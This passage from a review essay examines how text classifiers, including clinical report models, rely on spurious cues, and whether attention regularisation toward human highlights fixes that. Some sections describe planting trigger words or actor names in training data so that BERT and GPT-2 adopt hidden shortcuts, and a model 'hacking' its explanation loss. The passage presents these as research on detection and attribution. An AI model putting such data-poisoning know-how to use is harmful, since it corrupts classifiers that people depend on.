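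Templates and copying add to the problem. Staff often carry old text forward into new notes, and *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reviews evidence that this repetition affects both care and prediction models. According to *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026), models learn spurious associations from templates and automatically imported data, and these associations fail at other institutions. But when the same study removed templated and copied text from notes, models extracted information and predicted outcomes about as well as before. The models evidently did not need that text, but this result doesn't show whether they had been using it, and the same limitation applies to the results from pathology models trained on complements.

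In the clearest clinical demonstration, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) edited the input to a classifier that decides whether a chest X-ray report contains an abnormal finding. Normal reports often mention the examination, while abnormal ones name the disease. When the phrase "chest examination" was added to every report, which does not change any correct label, the share of normal reports that the model classified correctly rose by 2.1% and the share of abnormal ones fell by 2.2%. The average effect is small, but the phrase alone caused it. The model also labelled an invented sentence as normal although the sentence described signs of disease found in the examination.

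Most other clinical evidence is a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which is harder to interpret. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, studied OncoID, a program that picks out the pathology reports a cancer registry needs. It was 98.6% accurate in Seattle, where its training reports came from. In Kentucky it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the reports the registry did not need, compared with 9.7% for a model of the same design trained on Kentucky reports.

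Local wording is a plausible explanation, but the selection of the test set complicates the comparison. Since late 2023, most new reports have reached Kentucky's staff only if the Seattle model flagged them, so many of the unneeded reports that staff labelled are in the test set because that model had wrongly flagged them. Among staff-labelled reports, the Seattle model's false-positive rate was 81.9%, compared with 29.0% for the Kentucky model. The rest of the test set consists of reports that the Seattle model had rejected, which favours it just as strongly, so the overall rates depend on the proportion of reports from each group.

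A classifier may also learn the habits of the people who labelled its data. Reviewers re-read 300 reports that staff had labelled "needed" and decided that 62 were not. The Kentucky model had flagged 61 of those 62. It may have learned the local staff's habit of keeping doubtful reports, but Hands and colleagues had also trained it to miss as few cases as possible, which could explain the result too.

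Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a model on nurses' notes from emergency departments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect model. It stayed at 0.84 over four later years at the Melbourne hospital that supplied the training notes, but was 0.78 at a regional hospital. Notes there were about twice as long, and self-harm more often involved swallowing medication. Even a model that had learned only genuine signs of self-harm could do worse on a different mix of cases, so the lower score doesn't establish that this model relied on spurious correlations.

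The size of the loss varies. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports that macro F1 fell from 0.92 on notes from Bern to 0.88 on American ones. It also notes that doctors in Bern often list stroke patients' other conditions together in a section on risk factors. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* found no significant loss at two other hospitals, despite different surgeons and a different mix of operations, though all the hospitals belonged to one health system. Many projects never run such a test. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a review of 226 studies, found that 161 used documents from a single institution.

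Testing models on reports from laboratories that supplied no training texts could help explain why rationale-only models do badly. If models trained on whole reports do better because of laboratory artifacts, the 8.4-percentage-point gap in the base pathology model's accuracy should shrink on these reports. If the gap stays the same, laboratory artifacts are unlikely to be the main cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

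### Planting a shortcut

With real data, researchers have to infer which cues a model uses, but they can avoid this by planting a cue themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to find out which attribution methods can be trusted.

They copied texts from a real dataset, inserted made-up words and labeled each copy according to those words, regardless of what the text said. In the simplest version, one made-up word meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a second version, these words counted only if a third made-up word was also present, and in another, the order of two words determined the label. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. In the versions that depended on several words, some original texts also received a single made-up word but kept their labels, so that the presence of such a word alone would not identify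 the altered copies.

Next they checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On new texts with planted words, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data got 50% right, the same as guessing. The planted words must therefore have determined the predictions of the models trained on mixed data. An attribution method passes the test if it ranks those words above all others.

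The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted, as a range across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word. The figures for integrated gradients and LIME are from one of the better settings.

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
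|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The crudest method was the best for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM. Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its size reduced the score to between 0.34 and 0.46. On long film reviews, gradient × input scored 1.00 for the LSTM with one planted word but only 0.35 with two. Such failures could easily cause a low overlap with human highlights. However, all the figures come from a single training run per model, and the planted words, unlike most real artifacts, predict the label perfectly and mean nothing else.

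Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue, actors' names. They put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative ones reduced it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the opposite label's actor. The effect was measurable even at 0.1%, and accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name matched its label only 80% of the time.

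In the pathology training set, 0.1% would be about 87 reports. A film review cut down to a sentence or two contains less competing evidence than a pathology report, so the sensitivity may differ, but an artifact does not have to be common to affect a classifier.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the names through the network to a few attention components that pushed the prediction towards a label. Switching these off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. An attribution method built on those components separated the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients and about as well as LIME. It also left a wider margin between the two sets of scores. The method could still attribute the prediction to punctuation, as attention does in medical coding.

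Deleted evidence seems harder to find than inserted evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied features that a second network extracts from a language model's internal representations. Attribution methods scored 0.792 for finding inserted signs of sentiment but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. The methods also correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects of changing the features. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence about a model than it seems, especially if the methods share a weakness.

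### Three cues in one pathology report

Here is another invented report with the label "colon" and the expert's highlight in bold.

> Harbour Street Laboratory. Specimen: right hemicolectomy. Diagnosis: **primary adenocarcinoma of the colon.** Comment: the findings confirm a colonic primary.

Three unhighlighted cues point to the same label. The comment is redundant because it repeats the diagnosis. The specimen is valid context because a right hemicolectomy removes the right half of the colon. The header is an artifact because the laboratory works for a bowel-cancer screening programme, so most of its reports in the training data are about the colon.

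Suppose three classifiers decide between "colon" and "not colon", each using the highlight and a different one of these cues. In log-odds, each has a bias of −1 and adds 3 for the highlight and 3 for its cue. All three give the full report a probability of 0.993, and the highlight has the same sufficiency (0.89) and comprehensiveness (0.11) for each. As in the earlier log-odds example, a reader cannot tell from these scores whether a classifier's cue is sound evidence or an artifact.

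Edits to the text can show what a classifier uses. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that reverses the correct label. Replacing the header with one from a laboratory that mostly reports breast cancer is an invariance test. Suppose the new header adds −3 to the score of the model that uses headers.

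The specimen needs a sensitivity test, which works only if the diagnosis does not already name the colon. The researcher first changes both statements of the diagnosis to "primary adenocarcinoma of the organ sampled", which adds nothing in any of the models. The researcher then changes the specimen to a partial gastrectomy (removal of part of the stomach), which changes the correct label. Suppose this counts −3 for the model that uses specimens.

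| Version of the report | Correct label | Model using the comment | Model using the specimen | Model using the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Colon | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Highlight deleted | Colon | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Highlight and comment deleted | Colon | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Header swapped | Colon | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.269 |
| Diagnosis says "organ sampled", colon specimen | Colon | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
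| Diagnosis says "organ sampled", stomach specimen | Not colon | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.881 |
| Another laboratory's report, without any of the three cues | Colon | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Deleting both copies of the diagnosis shows that they are redundant. Swapping the header changes only the prediction that relies on the artifact, and makes it wrong. When the specimen line is edited, one model correctly predicts "stomach", while the model that uses the header still predicts "colon" with a probability of 0.881.

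Testing the three models on data from another laboratory does not distinguish them. If that laboratory writes no comments, records specimens as code numbers and uses an unfamiliar header, all three lose the same amount of confidence. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital therefore shows that a model generalizes poorly, but not that it relied on an artifact.

A real classifier probably uses all three cues to some extent, so a researcher would make each edit in many reports and compare the average changes. A pathologist should confirm that the edits affect the correct label as intended. Sound context can still mislead, as the liver biopsy could in the first invented report, and even the header is useful as long as the model is used at the same hospital on similar patients.

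A header swap can also miss the problem, because a model could still recognise a laboratory from its templates and stock phrases. The safeguard proposed for the brain scans applies here too, using a test sample in which every laboratory contributes the same mix of cancers. Neither check needs new highlights or a new model, so a registry could run both on a classifier it already uses.

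## Training models to use human rationales

If a header swap shows that a classifier relies on a laboratory's name, a registry could try to retrain it to use the diagnosis instead. Researchers have been trying to train models to rely on the words annotators highlight since 2007. Each attempt has two outcomes to check: whether the model comes to rely on those words and whether it classifies better. Better accuracy alone doesn't show that the model relies on different words, because many changes to training can raise accuracy.

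These methods train on the whole document and use the highlight to guide the model to the parts that matter. This differs from training on rationales alone and from adding highlights as extra training texts, as Metzner and colleagues did with pathology reports.

### Making the score depend on the highlight

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, which in their version gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A positive total means a positive review. For each highlighted passage in a training review, they made a contrast copy of the review without that passage. They then required the original to score higher than the copy by some margin μ:

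score(review) − score(review without the passage) ≥ μ

The signs are reversed for negative reviews. The learning algorithm could break the requirement, but with a penalty. Because the model records only whether a word occurs, a highlighted word that also appears elsewhere in the review cancels out. Apart from an adjustment for the review's length, the requirement is therefore that the weights of the words found only in the deleted passage add up to at least μ. Meeting it actually changes what this kind of model relies on, because the score is just the sum of the weights.

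With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as just to label it. Highlighting was still the better use of their time, because 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and 1,600 reviews with only labels gave 88.5%. Metzner and colleagues gave the opposite advice, but they already had more than 50 times as many documents.

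Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary support vector machines on reviews with the rationales removed and on the rationales alone. Both did significantly worse than those trained on full reviews, and the ones trained on rationales alone did worst. The loss from removing the highlights is clearer here than in the pathology experiment, perhaps because the annotator marked eight or nine passages per review, whereas most pathology reports have one short highlight.

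The study did not include contrast copies made by deleting random passages, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra constraints on the weights rather than from which words the annotator chose.

### Attention regularisation

A transformer has no single weight for each word, so later researchers applied the pressure to its attention weights. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Attention regularisation adds a second term:

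total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch between attention and highlights

The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. To measure the mismatch, researchers turn the highlight into a target pattern of attention, often by dividing attention equally among the highlighted words and giving the other words none.

Suppose the text is "tumour of the colon" and the expert highlighted only "colon". The target is 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the model's attention is 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average squared difference is 0.175. With a classification loss of 0.30 and a λ of 2, the total loss is 0.65. If the attention shifts to 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the average squared difference falls to 0.015 and the total loss to 0.33, even if the prediction stays the same.

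BERT has twelve layers with twelve sets of attention weights each, and researchers often regularise only one layer or a few sets to match the human highlights. The main weakness of this method is that the network can match the highlights there while information from other words reaches the prediction through the rest of the network.

### Why closer imitation may not help

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton and colleagues instead trained the selector of a select-then-predict model to imitate human highlights. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the selector's overlap with human highlights (token F1), both in per cent.

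| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT on full texts | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Selector trained without highlights | 67.2 (22.2) | 88.3 (22.6) | 88.9 (40.6) |
| Selector trained to imitate highlights | 67.0 (46.5) | 90.7 (68.4) | 87.8 (58.7) |
| Best modified version | 71.2 (57.1) | 91.5 (81.2) | 90.1 (59.6) |

Imitation greatly increased the overlap on all three datasets, but it raised accuracy only on FEVER. On MultiRC the overlap more than doubled and accuracy fell slightly.

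One reason is that ordinary imitation penalises every error equally, although omitting relevant text does more harm than adding irrelevant text. Another is that some highlights mislead the model. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly when given only the human rationale in 26% of cases, but it would have answered 27% of those questions correctly with the full passage. A selector that copied these highlights perfectly would therefore lose some correct answers.

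Carton and colleagues tried four changes. Three of them were penalising omissions more heavily, selecting whole sentences, and marking the selected words as important instead of hiding the others. The best MultiRC model used all three. It found 78% of the highlighted words, although fewer than half of the words it selected were highlighted. The fourth change, ignoring highlights that misled the predictor, did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from.

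The best versions were chosen from 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for E-SNLI, which tends to overstate their accuracy. Their predictors could also read the whole text, because the selected words were marked and the rest were left in. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee that the selected words produced the prediction. The most accurate models are therefore poor evidence that accuracy improved because of greater reliance on human rationales.

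### Checking reliance with other attribution methods

Studies of attention regularisation had usually judged its success by comparing the trained attention weights with the human highlights. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, asked whether attribution methods not used in the training would also show a change. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the link between this kind of training and reliance on plausible words.

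Researchers trained a version of RoBERTa on SST, a dataset of short snippets from film reviews, and tested it on SST and several sets of longer reviews. One condition used the top layer's attention as the training signal, and another used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They checked the results with ALTI and DecompX, which trace information from each word through the whole network. Each result is an average over 15 training runs.

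Each agreement score in the table is the chance, in per cent, that a random rationale word gets a higher attribution score than a random word outside the rationale. Random attribution scores would give 50. "Joint" means ordinary regularisation, and "forced" means training had to bring the mismatch close to the lowest achievable value.

| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | Macro F1, SST | Macro F1, long film reviews |
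|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled that layer's agreement with the human rationales, but the agreement of DecompX's attributions stayed almost the same. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately, only the top one had changed. They describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss, because training lowered that loss without clearly changing which words the network used.

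Joint training with rollout barely changed any attribution score, including rollout's own, yet the average F1 on long film reviews still rose by 1.7 points. Greater reliance on rationale words can therefore hardly explain the improvement. The improvements are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points without regularisation. Regularisation raised the average partly by reducing the number of runs that turned out badly.

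The other attributions changed substantially only under forced training on a method that covers the whole network, and those models classified less accurately. Forced training on gradient × input reduced F1 on long film reviews to 75.8. Across models, agreement with human rationales did not predict accuracy on the new kinds of text.

Accuracy may have fallen partly because SST's computed rationales can omit words that a classifier needs. Forcing a model to rely on better highlights might lower accuracy less. The experiment also covers only one task and one network, and none of the training used random words as a target.

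### Random words as a control

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included that control. Earlier researchers had reported improvements from spreading attention evenly or directing it away from informative words, so it was unclear whether the human highlights caused the gains.

For each training text, the researchers randomly selected as many tokens as humans had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. They then trained BERT and DeBERTa, a related transformer, to attend to either the human or the random selection. A third condition encouraged the models to spread their attention evenly. The texts were long film reviews, SST, hate speech and comments for or against a topic, and training sets ranged from 100 texts to the full collection. The researchers also compared five ways of measuring the mismatch between the models' attention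 and its target.

The raw mismatch can be tiny in long texts. For the film reviews, the average squared error in an untrained BERT was below one millionth. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the mismatch to the size of the classification loss before searching for the best λ, which varied widely between datasets and measures.

Regularisation helped most when there were few training texts, but random tokens often helped as much as human highlights. With 500 film reviews, BERT's macro F1 was 0.74 without regularisation. Regularisation using squared error raised it to 0.92 with human highlights and 0.80 with random tokens, while absolute error raised it to 0.81 with human highlights and 0.92 with random tokens. Each score is the average of only three runs, and the unregularised runs had a standard deviation of 0.16.

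The SST results are more striking because the random target there covers most of the tokens outside the rationale. An average text has 22 tokens, of which 10 belong to the rationale, leaving only 12 to choose from. With 500 training texts and squared error, BERT still scored 0.86 with the random target, compared with 0.87 with the rationale and 0.85 without regularisation, so teaching it to attend to the random target did no harm.

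Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the regularisation term acts as noise that makes it harder for a network to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only do well in training by memorising. Ordinary BERT started to memorise after about 100 training steps, but regularised BERT did not, and human and random targets had similar effects. Noise could explain why random tokens help, but this test does not show how much of the gain on real labels comes from it. Training the model to spread its attention evenly gave results similar to no regularisation, so not every kind of attention regularisation helps.

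They also used SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from how the output changes when different combinations of words are present. On SST with 500 training texts, the agreement between BERT's attention and human rationales was 0.82 after training on human rationales and 0.53 after training on random tokens, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP's agreement was 0.63 and 0.61. Across the experiments, SHAP's agreement with human rationales rose with classification performance rather than with the attention weights' agreement.

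### A planted shortcut

Human highlights had a clearer advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the data. In some of 500 film reviews, they replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks if the review was positive, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks if it was negative. They tested the models on reviews with the same shortcut, unmodified reviews, and reviews with the shortcut reversed. The table gives macro F1 for BERT trained using squared error to measure the mismatch.

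| Share of training reviews altered | Attention target | Same shortcut | Unmodified | Reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 25% | Human highlights | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 50% | None | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Human highlights | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 50% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
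| 75% | Human highlights | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 75% | Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, human highlights raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random tokens raised it only to 0.57. The random tokens excluded the planted punctuation, so the larger gain from human highlights must have come at least partly from which words the annotators chose, rather than only from steering attention away from the punctuation. Human highlights also beat random tokens with three of the other four measures of mismatch and did about as well with the fourth.

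On reviews with the shortcut reversed, however, F1 was still 0.01, because the network relied on the punctuation almost every time it was present. Training on human highlights seems to have led it to use the reviewer's words as well, which helped when the punctuation gave no signal, but did not stop it from using the shortcut. A pathology classifier that behaved the same way would do better on reports without a familiar header but still make mistakes when a header pointed to the wrong organ.

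Stronger regularisation might help more. When half of the training reviews contained the shortcut, raising λ improved performance on reversed reviews if the target was human highlights. Regularisation also made DeBERTa less susceptible to the shortcut. With the shortcut in 75% of the reviews and absolute error as the measure of mismatch, DeBERTa's F1 on reversed reviews was 0.05 without regularisation, 0.20 with random tokens and 0.37 with human highlights, though the last figure varied widely between runs. The published DeBERTa scores for squared error are identical for human and random targets in every test, which looks like a copying error.

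For BERT in the 75% condition, SHAP's agreement with human highlights was 0.54 without regularisation and 0.55 with human highlights, even though performance on unmodified reviews had improved so much. SHAP can therefore miss a change that matters. In the other experiments, SHAP did not follow the attention weights, but this is only weak evidence that those models kept using the same words.

### The claims for hate speech detection

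Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They train one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights to match human highlights in offensive and hateful posts. They report explanations 2.4 times better than those from earlier methods, and describe them as both closer to those highlights and more faithful.

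The figure of 2.4 comes from a measure that counts an explanation as correct if more than half of the words that appear in either the explanation or the human highlight appear in both. The new method scored 0.539, and the best earlier method scored 0.222. But Eilertsen and colleagues calculated this overlap from the same attention weights they had trained to match the highlights. Ferreira and colleagues found that such weights can change dramatically while the results of other attribution methods change little.

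The evidence for greater faithfulness is mixed. Keeping only the most-attended words preserved the rationale-trained model's prediction better than ordinary BERT's. Its confidence rose by 0.013, while ordinary BERT's fell by 0.057. But deleting those words reduced the rationale-trained model's confidence by 0.417, less than the 0.447 for ordinary BERT. We would expect a larger reduction if the trained model relied more on the words its attention picked out, although deletion scores from separately trained models are hard to compare.

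Classification performance hardly changed. Across a series of runs with increasingly strong regularisation, macro F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend, while overlap with the highlights rose steadily. Results were similar whichever set of upper-layer attention weights was trained. This fits the idea that one small part of the network can learn to reproduce highlights without much effect on the rest. Fairness results were mixed: the model was better than ordinary BERT at separating hateful posts that mention an identity group from harmless posts that do not, but worse at telling toxic from normal posts when both mention such a group.

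Eilertsen and colleagues did not report a comparison with random tokens. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) later trained the same kind of model with randomly sampled tokens as the target. On the English posts, macro F1 was 0.659 with random tokens and 0.682 with human highlights. On Portuguese Instagram comments, the two were almost equal, at 0.904 and 0.906. These results come from a single random seed, so they cannot establish whether the English difference is real.

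The overlap scores give another reason to doubt this control. On the English posts, the model trained on random tokens overlapped with the human highlights at least as well as the model trained on the highlights (0.557 against 0.539). Unrelated words should not produce that result, so the random tokens may have come partly from the annotators' highlights. Only two of the studies discussed here trained models on random tokens, those by Herrewijnen and colleagues and by Muscato and colleagues, and only the first provides a clean comparison.

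Some methods do not train attention. One adds a contrastive loss based on human rationales to ordinary training, then searches for models that balance classification performance and plausibility differently. In experiments with several models and datasets, explanations became much more plausible with no loss of faithfulness, and the loss of performance was sometimes negligible. Because this approach does not depend on a particular attribution method, the results are less open to the objection that training changed only the weights used to measure success. But an explanation can become more plausible without the model relying less on a shortcut. Testing for that would require reversing a known shortcut, as in the punctuation experiment, or swapping the headers of pathology reports, both before and after training.
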